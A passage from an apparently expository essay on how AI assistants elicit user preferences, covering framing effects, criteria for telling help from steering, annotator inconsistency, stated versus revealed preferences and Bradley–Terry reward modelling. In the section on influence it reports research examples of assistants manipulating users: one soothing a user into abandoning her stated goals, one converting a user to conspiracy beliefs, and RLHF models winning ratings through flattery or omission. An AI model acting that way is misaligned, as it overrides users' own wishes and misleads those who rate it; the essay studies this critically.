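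This seems to conflict with CoPref, since a beginner can't answer an early question about attributes. But the participants chose the reply they liked, and nobody measured whether it helped them work out what they wanted. Most people also know enough about films to name a genre, while few first-time buyers could name a lug depth. An assistant could reconcile the two findings by asking first about attributes the user certainly knows, then showing items as soon as it reaches an unfamiliar one. Showing two contrasting items is safer than showing one, because the user can easily end up judging everything else against a single example.

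### Building a preference with care

Decision researchers faced a similar problem long before AI assistants. Economists who want to put a price on something nobody sells, such as a cleaner lake, often ask people how much they would pay for it. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) argue that people have strong feelings about such things but no dollar figure in mind.

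In a 1979 experiment, people judged how serious a loss to society various kinds of death were, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for the other, but both gave nearly the same multiples. The first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the standard, or about $910,000, and the second rated it at 0.89 times, or about $8,900. People agreed closely on which deaths were worse, but the dollar values depended on the standard the researchers chose.

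Gregory and colleagues conclude that the designer of such a survey should work like an architect, who builds something sound, and not like an archaeologist, who uncovers what is already there. Their method has four steps:

1. List everything about the decision that matters to the people it affects.
2. Have people score each of these things separately and say how much each matters relative to the others, checking that their answers fit together.
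3. Combine the scores into a total.
4. Vary the scores and weights to see whether the result changes.

People asked to list what matters to them can leave out important things. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down everything relevant to choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a prepared list of 28. On average, they ticked 6.0 objectives they had thought of themselves and 7.6 they hadn't. Some of those ticks may reflect the list's suggestions more than the students' own preferences, since ticking "availability of electives" takes little effort. But when the students ranked the objectives, 71% of them had overlooked at least one of their own top five.

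An assistant could also show the user a list, but whoever writes the list then influences what the user cares about. Gentler prompts can also help people remember what matters to them. In three later experiments, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people came up with more objectives of their own, and equally good ones, when they saw category names. Challenging them to do better also worked when they were warned that they had missed something important. Giving them sample objectives helped less. An assistant could therefore say, "People often forget something that matters to them. Is there anything else about timing, money or comfort?" This takes a few seconds to answer and doesn't mention either flight.

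The remaining steps also work on a small scale. Suppose Flight B lands at 10 a.m. on the day of the wedding dinner and Flight A lands at 5 p.m. The assistant tells the guest this and asks them to compare three gains: saving $240, travelling for seven fewer hours, and having an afternoon to rest before the dinner. The guest says that the rest matters twice as much as the money, and the money one and a half times as much as the shorter journey. By those answers, the rest should matter three times as much as the shorter journey, so the assistant checks whether the guest agrees.

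If the guest agrees, the shorter journey gets a weight of 2, the money 3 and the rest 6. Flight B scores 2 + 6 = 8 and Flight A scores 3. Flight B would still win if the weight for the rest fell from 6 to 2, so the guest doesn't need to be exact.

Adding up the scores only works if people value each gain independently of the others, and Gregory and colleagues tell analysts to check for this repeatedly. Here two gains overlap, because one reason to want a shorter journey is to arrive less tired. The overlap doesn't change the result, since Flight B would win by 6 to 3 even without the shorter journey. But if the assistant had left arriving less tired off the list, Flight A would have won by 3 to 2. The method makes the guest's reasoning visible, but whoever decides which gains to compare can still influence the result.

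It also takes at least three questions where a micro-query takes one, so it suits a choice with serious consequences better than a choice of seat. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) proposed a "building code" for such questions, with guidelines to prevent faults in how people construct a preference. They stress that the right code depends on its purpose. An airline that wants to predict what hurried customers will click on should probably have them answer quickly. An assistant booking a trip for someone should help them think it over, even if they choose a flight they would never have clicked on in a hurry.

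### When help becomes steering

At least four criteria could separate helping someone form a preference from steering them towards one:

- The user is better informed afterwards.
- The choice survives a change of framing.
- The user endorses the choice later.
- The system would have asked in the same way if it had nothing to gain.

Suppose the assistant tells the wedding guest that the layover on Flight A lasts from midnight until seven in the morning, but doesn't mention that Flight B has a connection of only 45 minutes. If the guest then picks Flight B, they are better informed than before but have still been steered. Under a stricter version of the criterion, the assistant fails if it left out anything it knew that would have changed the choice. This is harder to satisfy in a short question, which can't include everything the assistant knows, so the assistant has to judge which facts could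 matter to this traveller.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a version of the reframing criterion in 2009 to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. In their approach, Flight B is better for a traveller than Flight A if the traveller never picks A when B is available, however the flights are presented. In the earlier example where losses counted twice as much as gains, the criterion ranks the flights for travellers who valued an hour at more than $69 or less than $17, but not for those in between, whose choice depended on the framing.

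Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst ignore framings that led people to misunderstand their options. That could justify throwing out answers to the "exhausting" question if the word gave travellers a false idea of the layover. This rule doesn't help an analyst choose between "$240 more to arrive seven hours sooner" and "seven hours longer to save $240", because both are accurate and easy to understand.

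Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) doubt that people have a true preference that is independent of how a choice is framed. They argue that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them, so that correcting the distortions would leave the true preference. But someone in a cafeteria who takes the cake or the fruit depending on which is at the front needn't have made a mistake. They may just feel more like eating whatever they see first, and they couldn't work out which feeling is the real one even with perfect reasoning.

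This objection is convincing for a traveller who values an hour at around $40 and can defend either flight. It is less convincing when the guest picks a flight that lands after the dinner, because they want to be at the dinner whatever the question's wording. Sugden would prefer to judge a system by the opportunities it gives people to get what they want, whether or not those wants are consistent. By that standard, an assistant would do well to show both flights and make switching easy. But the standard is less useful if the assistant produced the want.

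A system can influence whether a user later endorses a preference it helped them form, since people tend to like what they have chosen. This makes later endorsement an unreliable test of whether the system chose the preference for them. The test still seems natural, because people often thank a friend who talked them into something. Kanwal and Tran include it in their proposal for AI alignment, which says people should still support what happened when they judge it by the preferences they end up with.

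In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example of an assistant changing what its user wants. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice goes back to eating badly and is truly content, although she would have been horrified at the start. Because she endorses the result, the assistant passes a test based on the user's later approval.

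Asking people about the method as well as the result would strengthen the criterion. Before the trip, the guest would probably have agreed to an assistant that warns them about nights in airports, but not to one that picks adjectives to sell them the more expensive flight, even if they later enjoyed it. Alice had stated her wishes about the method in advance, and the assistant ignored them.

The last criterion is whether the system steers users for its owner's benefit. If a travel assistant's owner earns a 5% commission, it makes $57 from Flight B and $45 from Flight A. A developer could swap the commissions and see whether the assistant words its questions differently. Unlike endorsement, this test doesn't depend on anything the user says. But a system can still steer people when its owner has nothing to gain, for example if a language model writes "exhausting" only because the word often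 appears near "layover".

A system can also gain from steering when no money is involved. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles judging a system by people's final preferences, because human raters compare responses after reading them. A model can then earn a higher score by persuading the raters through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. So the developer in the commission test would also have to consider what the model's training rewarded.

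The facts and motives criteria are the most practical because a developer can check them before any user sees the question. The other two rely on answers that the question may already have influenced, though reframing helps identify users with no settled preference. When a choice meets the facts and motives criteria but changes with the framing, the assistant could say that the two flights are about equally good for this traveller. Knowing this may keep the traveller from feeling that they have failed to find a right answer.

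### Models of influence on preferences

Some researchers have tried to build the influence of AI on preferences into the mathematics of training. In the usual approach, a system chooses actions to maximize a total reward, and the rule for calculating that reward never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world. The total reward is then

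*R*<sub>θ</sub>(action 1) + *R*<sub>θ</sub>(action 2) + … + *R*<sub>θ</sub>(action *H*)

and someone has to decide which θ to use for each action.

In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 before he is converted, and rates each further exposure at +100 afterwards. If the system scores each exposure by the preferences Bob has at the time, three exposures are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and converting him becomes the best plan. If it uses his final preferences, a single exposure is enough to make converting him the best plan. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences to use and find a weakness in each.

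| Objective | Preferences that judge each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that moment | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final | Those they have at the end | Ignores any objections they had earlier |
| Initial | Those they had at the start | Can lock people into their old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the AI | Gives up on improvements the AI could help with, and can still reward bad influence |
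| Constrained real-time | Current ones, but the AI may not change how they develop | Often leaves the AI little to do |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

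Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection applies most directly to the privileged objective, which depends on the case for treating one set of preferences as correct. ParetoUD avoids choosing a correct set by requiring the system to do at least as well as inaction according to every version of the person. In the flight example, the assistant could warn the guest that a flight lands after the dinner, because both a thrifty guest and a comfort-loving one would want to know. It could not encourage them to spend $240 on seven hours, since the thrifty guest would object. ParetoUD therefore permits help with requirements but little help with trade-offs, which are the subject of most micro-queries.

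Kanwal and Tran object that a rule which doing nothing always satisfies will often recommend doing nothing. They accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and propose five limits on how:

- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't set people's momentary wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** people should still support the outcome later.
- **Bounded influence:** their preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would otherwise have been.
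- **Epistemic integrity:** the system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open, for example by booking a refundable ticket.

Their model also separates what a system does, such as booking a flight, from how it presents information and asks for input. Designers control the presentation, so they are responsible for its effects. This distinction helps with a fixed questionnaire, but it is less clear when a language model writes each question, because the wording is then something the system does.

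Bounded influence is the limit that applies most directly to repeated micro-queries. It requires the gap between the person's expected preferences with the system and without it, summed over time, to stay within a budget. Suppose a traveller would have kept valuing an hour at $30, but an assistant's loaded questions raise this to $45. Over ten trips, the $15 gap uses 150 units of the budget.

An honest explanation of what a night in an airport is like might also raise the value a user places on an hour from $30 to $45, and it would count just as much against the limit. Epistemic integrity doesn't reliably separate an honest explanation from a loaded question either, because it forbids making beliefs less accurate, and a loaded question can change how much weight someone gives to a fact without changing what they believe about it. Kanwal and Tran present their limits as a starting point and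 leave many details open, including how to measure these quantities.

The budget also depends on what the traveller's preferences would have been without the assistant. That comparison isn't neutral, because a traveller with no assistant would probably book on an airline's website, which has its own defaults and advertising. Kanwal and Tran say that the right comparison depends on the context, and they suggest comparing educational software with a human tutor. For flights, the comparison might be with a travel agent who earns the same fee whichever ticket the customer buys.

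## How can one tell whether an answer reflects the user or the question?

When the traveller taps "Flight B", they may have wanted the faster flight all along, or the word "exhausting" may have put them off the other one. The assistant receives the same answer either way. Ghafouri and colleagues write a person's response as *r*(*x*, *c*), where *x* is what the question is about and *c* covers how and when the question is asked, including its wording and order. Someone who asks once sees the response under only one *c*, so they can't tell how much of it is due to *x*. To find out, they have to keep *x* the same and change *c*.

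### Four checks

| Check | With the two flights | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again later | Repeat the question a few days afterwards | Random answers and passing moods | Any bias that is present both times, and people who simply remember their first answer |
| Ask in equivalent words | "$240 more to arrive seven hours sooner", then "seven hours longer to save $240" | Answers that depend on the wording | Biases that both wordings share |
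| Reverse the order | List Flight B first | People who tap whatever is on top | Biases unrelated to position |
| Compare answers with choices | See which flights the traveller actually books | Stated preferences that don't guide behaviour | Biases in how the booking site presents the flights |

The most thorough study to repeat a question is *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which people chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, sometimes with their positions swapped. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs.

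Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people sometimes broke with their usual choice. They took longer over those answers (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair), and they wavered most when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. After each choice, a confirmation step showed them which patient was about to get the kidney and offered a button to go back, but they changed their answers less than 2% of the time.

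Preferences between AI responses may be less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

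A figure like 68% is hard to interpret because different patterns of answering can produce it. Leaving ties aside, suppose people have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and in effect toss a coin in the rest. They will give the same answer twice in 36% + ½ × 64% = 68% of comparisons. If they instead always have a leaning and follow it 80% of the time, they will give the same answer twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons. The first case resembles Converse's non-attitudes and the second Zaller's competing considerations. Asking each question two or three times can't separate them, because both cases also predict the same answer three times running in 52% of comparisons. If each question were asked ten times, however, the answer would never change in 36% of comparisons in the first case and 11% in the second.

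An assistant will rarely get ten rounds with a user. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. This is feasible for paid annotators but not for a shopper who answers five questions in total.

The change in answers after rewording a question should be compared with the change when the same question is repeated. If 12% of answers change on repetition, a 12% change after rewording is no evidence that the wording affected them. Judging whether two wordings are equivalent is also difficult. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines for a labelling task reduced agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72 (1 is perfect), even though the annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

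Repeating a question with the options reversed catches people who choose by position, which repeating it in the same order would not. In the earlier example of 1,000 travellers, the 200 who tapped whichever flight was on top would pick the same flight if asked again in the same order, but would switch if the order were reversed. If each traveller sees only one order, comparing the two groups shows how many people the order sways but not which ones.

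*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined two checks by showing people pairs of AI responses again after a delay and in reverse order. People repeated their exact rating on a five-point scale in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on what they were rating. This consistency is fairly reassuring, but they were judging how similar the responses were, not which they preferred.

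Someone can pass all of these checks and still have interpreted the question differently than the assistant intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators rating how "helpful" a response is. One may take the word to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can apply their meaning consistently. Similarly, if an assistant asks "How important is a short trip?", one traveller may think of hours in transit and another of days away from home. Each will repeat their answer next week, and the second may pay $240 for something they never asked for.

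Developers can look for such differences by asking a few people what they took the question to mean, which survey researchers call a cognitive interview. They can also check whether groups that agree on related questions disagree on this one. Showing the two fares and durations reduces the problem because it leaves less to interpret.

### How many people a split test needs

A split test gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and compares their answers. Each person answers only one version, so they can't repeat an earlier answer from memory or try to look consistent.

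Suppose that half of travellers choose Flight B after a neutral question, and a developer wants to know whether the "exhausting" version raises this to 60%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the wordings have the same effect (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size if it exists (the power). These two decisions supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the size of each group:

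*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.6, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the developer needs about 390 people per wording, or 780 altogether. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 55%, takes about 1,560 people per wording, while detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes only about 90. A company with millions of users can easily test that many people, but a small developer may be able to detect only the questions whose wording shifts answers the most. A developer who tests 20 harmless rewordings should expect about one false alarm.

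A split test can't show which of two accurate wordings is right. It compares averages, so it can also miss a wording that sways equal numbers of people in opposite directions.

It also cannot correct one person's answer. Suppose the loaded wording raises Flight B's share from 50% to 60% and pushes nobody the other way. Then one in six of the people who tap "Flight B" do so because of the wording. A developer could use that figure to correct for the bias when training a model, but cannot tell whether the wording changed a particular traveller's answer.

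Finally, the test requires many people to see the same wording. If a language model writes a new question for each traveller, the developer has to compare sets of instructions to the model instead, such as one that forbids adjectives and one that doesn't. The result is an average over all the questions the model wrote under each set.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to the kind of ratings that developers use in RLHF. They distinguish four kinds of response and recommend a different treatment for each. The examples and shares come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies. In 44 cases, a person's ratings of the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

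| Kind of response | Example | Share of the 44 cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person builds one from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
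| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the task or isn't paying attention | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training |

These shares describe only ratings that contradicted each other, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could think of no plausible preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk this way, but a person who gave "Hi there!" a 10 and later a 100 may have been rating the conversation around it.

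The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be, from 0 to 100, for an AI to help with each of 150 requests. Many of the requests were deliberately borderline. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings within seven pairs of similar requests and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found that 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) were inconsistent.

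This figure overstates the problem. In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other, for example because it concerned younger children. At least 106 of the 240 gaps come from people who agreed with them.

The other three pairs are a better test because the two requests in each pair ask for much the same thing in different words. Ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of these comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. No one rated the same request twice, so we can't tell how many of the large gaps would have appeared with identical wording.

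Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points, which was statistically significant for one pair but not the other. About 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are consistent only if those two people changed their ratings by far more than 15 points or most of the others changed theirs by just under 15. The survey is best treated as a pilot for a larger experiment.

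### What happens when inconsistent people are left out

In the paper's best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator by dividing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, by how much a random set of the same person's ratings varied. They then split the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five people, and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful".

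The paper's appendix gives a smaller number. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators, instead of all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, so 11.3% is the better estimate of what filtering does. That would still matter if the labels decided which requests a model refuses. But with borderline requests and five raters, removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some verdicts, so the useful figure is how many more flip when annotators are filtered by consistency.

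The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average rating by about 6.6 points. Such a filter would exclude a more lenient point of view, though it wouldn't obviously exclude one social group, since inconsistency wasn't usefully related to age, politics or the other traits the researchers examined.

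Some annotators who appear inconsistent may not be. For example, two annotators might rate many requests, half about privacy and half about money, with harmless and dangerous examples of each. The first rates by topic, giving every privacy request 80 and every money request 20. The second reads each request and gives the harmless ones 20 and the dangerous ones 80. The first annotator's ratings don't vary within a theme, so the ratio of within-theme to overall variation is 0, the best possible. The second's ratings vary as much within a theme as overall, so the ratio is about 1, the level expected from random grouping. A filter based on this ratio would keep the first annotator and remove the second, even though only the second considered the details of each request.

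Dropping people who change their answers when a question is repeated has a similar problem, because it can remove people who are torn. The earlier traveller with five competing considerations picked Flight A 70% of the time, so if asked twice, they would contradict themselves 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The filter would often drop this traveller but keep someone who taps the top option every time. The kidney experiment suggests this could happen in practice, since people there changed their answers mostly on close calls and after thinking for longer.

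*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded close calls from its data because "slightly better" judgments had proved unreliable. It kept only the "much better" judgments, which were 291 of the 673 comparisons that expressed a preference. Its model predicted 72.8% of people's preferences correctly, but that accuracy applies to clear cases, not the unclear ones an assistant has most reason to ask about.

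Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. They write that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model. Their case for running the checks is sound, and repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would cost only about $250. But the checks are better for finding bad questions than bad respondents. If many people contradict themselves on the same item, the developer can rewrite it without deciding whose opinion counts.

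### Are choices better evidence?

If what people say depends so much on how they are asked, an assistant could rely on what they do instead. Economists call the preferences people describe stated preferences, and those inferred from their choices revealed preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two as ways of instructing an AI agent. It introduces the problem with a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover.

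Their experiment used lotteries, with real money at stake. The 267 people in the analysis first chose between the two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. Then, with those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict from different information:

| What the agent knew | New choices predicted correctly |
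|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a choice out of 13. Two earlier choices predicted about as well as the written instructions, which is a more useful finding for micro-queries. The two choices had to be informative, meaning either hard choices between lotteries of similar value or choices designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices, where almost everyone picks the same lottery, reached only 68%.

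Claude's own descriptions did nearly as well as the choices, so this kind of preference can be put into words, but people didn't supply the right ones. They wrote 239 characters on average, compared with Claude's 1,546. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When people had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which isn't clearly better than chance. An assistant that asks "Would you rather tell me what you want or show me?" therefore can't count on a good answer.

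As in Handa and colleagues' test of OPEN, the task was to predict more choices in the same format, which gave choices an advantage. Ellis and Huang also point out that people's actions and words can differ for reasons such as impatience, and that it is then unclear which the agent should follow.

### When people explain their own choices

People may also misjudge what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people who regularly handle work email pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one in each pair they would rather have AI help them draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by importance.

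People ranked urgency as the top factor, but it had no relationship with which emails they had picked. Only effort clearly mattered. People also mentioned urgency more often over time, in 20% of the explanations they wrote while choosing and 66% of those they wrote at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to do the work".

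They then tested how well different weightings of the four factors predicted the 750 choices. Weights based on people's rankings predicted 57.7% correctly, which was worse than weighting all four factors equally (58.9%). Weights based on their choices predicted 61.3%. This comparison is somewhat biased against the rankings, because the choice-based weights were tested on the same choices used to derive them. The ranking-based weights also gave urgency 40% and effort 30%, although their average ranks were nearly tied at 2.06 and 2.18. Because the choices were between imaginary emails, the study compares two kinds of answer and doesn't show when people would really accept help. It does support Handa and colleagues' finding that people's rankings predict their choices poorly.

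Asking for much more information doesn't necessarily help. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, with ten questions about their lives and three to five follow-ups based on the answers. The participants then answered 25 everyday dilemmas in which values conflict. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy when it had the whole interview and 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer among the other participants would have scored 40.7%.

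To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model examine the 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. When the same model searched for relevant evidence without being shown anyone's answers, it found some in about half of all cases. In those cases, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer was right 48% of the time. The interviews did contain information about personality. GPT-5 identified people's self-reported Myers-Briggs personality type within two guesses 54% of the time with the follow-ups included, up from 33% without them.

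Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not the rules by which people decide. A traveller might explain at length that they value comfort, dislike waste and try to be flexible. Each of these is relevant to choosing between the two flights, but they don't settle whether seven hours are worth $240. The sample was small, and language models did all the auditing. The participants also answered each dilemma only once, so we don't know how predictable their answers were. If people would often answer the same dilemma differently a week later, no interview could predict their answers well. Even so, the results favour asking about the decision at hand over asking users to describe themselves.

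### Choices depend on the menu too

Past choices are not a neutral record either, because many of the influences described earlier, such as defaults, list order and an expensive third option, directly affect what people choose. People also tend to give the most prominent attribute more weight when choosing than when responding in other formats. Ellis and Huang's participants chose between lotteries that a researcher had selected to be informative, whereas an assistant that reads someone's booking history sees choices made on websites designed to sell something.

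A menu also limits what a choice can reveal. Suppose a traveller booked the cheaper flight on each of their last ten trips, and the faster alternative always cost $500 more and saved seven hours. Each booking shows at most that they value an hour at less than about $71 ($500 / 7). Flight B costs about $34 for each hour saved, so the ten bookings are consistent with preferring either flight. A system that summarized them as "always picks the cheapest" would book Flight A with unwarranted confidence. One question about the $240 price difference would be more informative than all ten bookings.

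A user's past choices are weaker evidence of their preferences if the assistant helped shape them. If ChatGPT preselects a budget of $100 to $150 and the buyer leaves it unchanged, the buyer still chooses what to purchase, but that choice partly reflects the preselected budget. A system that learned from the purchase would be treating its own guess as evidence of what the buyer wants.

The sources are most useful together because each has different weaknesses. If a traveller picks Flight B when a neutral question shows both fares, and has also paid for faster flights on a website that lists the cheapest first, they probably do want to save time. The website's order favoured the cheaper flights, so it can't explain those purchases.

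When the sources conflict, the model may currently be what decides which one counts. Ellis and Huang gave agents both the written instructions and the earlier choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. An assistant could instead ask the user about the conflict: "You said you'd rather save money, but you paid extra for a faster flight on your last three trips. Which matters more this time?" The question has to describe the user's past accurately, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that many people would accept a false description and then answer in line with it.

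## What should a system learn and remember from an answer?

When the traveller taps "Flight B", the assistant can book the flight and discard the answer. If it uses the answer to train a model or saves it in a profile, it needs a rule for inferring what the traveller values from one tap. The usual rules don't account for how the question was worded.

### From choices to values

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, review its many later versions. The model gives each option a value *u*, and the chance that someone prefers Flight B to Flight A is

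P(B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*u*<sub>B</sub> − *u*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>)

OPEN used this formula to choose questions about news articles. If the two flights have the same value, half of the answers should favour B, and if B is worth two units more, 88% should. The formula can also be used to estimate the difference in value from the answers. If a share P of them favours B, then B is worth ln(P / (1 − P)) units more than the other flight, a quantity known as the log-odds. When 40% choose Flight B, the result is ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.4, so B is worth about 0.4 units less.

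The predictions depend only on the difference between the values of A and B, so adding ten to both changes none of them. A system can therefore learn that travellers prefer A to B without learning whether they like either.

In a reward model, a neural network calculates the value from the prompt and the response. It is trained so that it can score responses nobody has compared, but this also carries mistakes over to new responses. If a loaded question leads people to choose the faster flight, the network can learn to give faster flights higher scores, even when those flights never appeared in a question.

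### Adding a term for the wording

The model can include other influences on a choice. Sports statisticians add a term for home advantage, because a team that wins at home may not be the stronger one. Fang and colleagues treat this as a special case of a more general model with extra terms. A term for the wording works similarly. If *d* is the true difference in value between the flights, and *w* is how far the question pushes people towards Flight B, then

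P(B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*d* + *w*)</sup>)

Suppose the true difference is −0.4, so 40% of travellers would choose Flight B in response to a neutral question. The "exhausting layover" question adds a shift of +1.0, which brings the sum to 0.6, and 65% choose Flight B. A system that leaves out *w* will conclude that the difference is 0.6 and that most travellers prefer the faster flight.

Collecting more answers makes this worse, because the system becomes surer of the wrong number:

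| Number of answers | Estimated difference | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | −0.7 to 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

With ten answers, the range still includes the true value of −0.4, but with 10,000 the system assigns almost all probability to false values. Averaging doesn't remove the push, because every answer contains the same one. A true difference of −0.4 with a push of 1.0 predicts exactly the same answers as a true difference of 0.6 with no push.

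A shift of 1.0 is plausible. In Simonson and Tversky's camera experiment, people split evenly between two cameras. When a third was also offered, 57% chose one of the original two and 22% chose the other. The estimated difference between those two therefore moved from zero to ln(57 / 22), or about 0.95, although neither camera had changed.

Statisticians can separate a team's strength from home advantage because teams also play away. Similarly, an assistant could ask some travellers a question that pushes the other way, such as "Would you like to save $240?" If this shifts the log-odds by −1.0, they become −1.4 and only 20% choose Flight B. Averaging the log-odds from the two questions gives (0.6 − 1.4) / 2 = −0.4, which is the true difference.

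This works only if the two shifts are equal and opposite. Suppose the second question has a shift of −0.4. Then 31% choose Flight B, and the average is −0.1 instead of −0.4. We can't detect the mistake from the answers, because two percentages aren't enough to determine the true difference and both shifts. We'd also see 65% and 31% if the true difference were −0.1 and the questions had shifts of 0.7 and −0.7.

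The one-line question about future health surveys shows that averaging the results of two opposite wordings can give a badly wrong estimate. About 92% of people chose to hear about the surveys when the wording was "Notify me", and about 29% did when it was "Do NOT notify me". Averaging the log-odds gives 68%. But if most people overlooked the word "NOT", as the figures suggest, 92% was roughly right and the average is far too low. Adding a third, neutral question helps only if the developer is willing to assume that its wording doesn't shift people's answers.

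Travellers may also form the preference while answering, a problem that no set of wordings can fix. In that case, *d* isn't a fact about them that existed before the questions. The average may still be useful, but it describes how people respond to a particular mixture of questions.

### How much do wrong labels matter?

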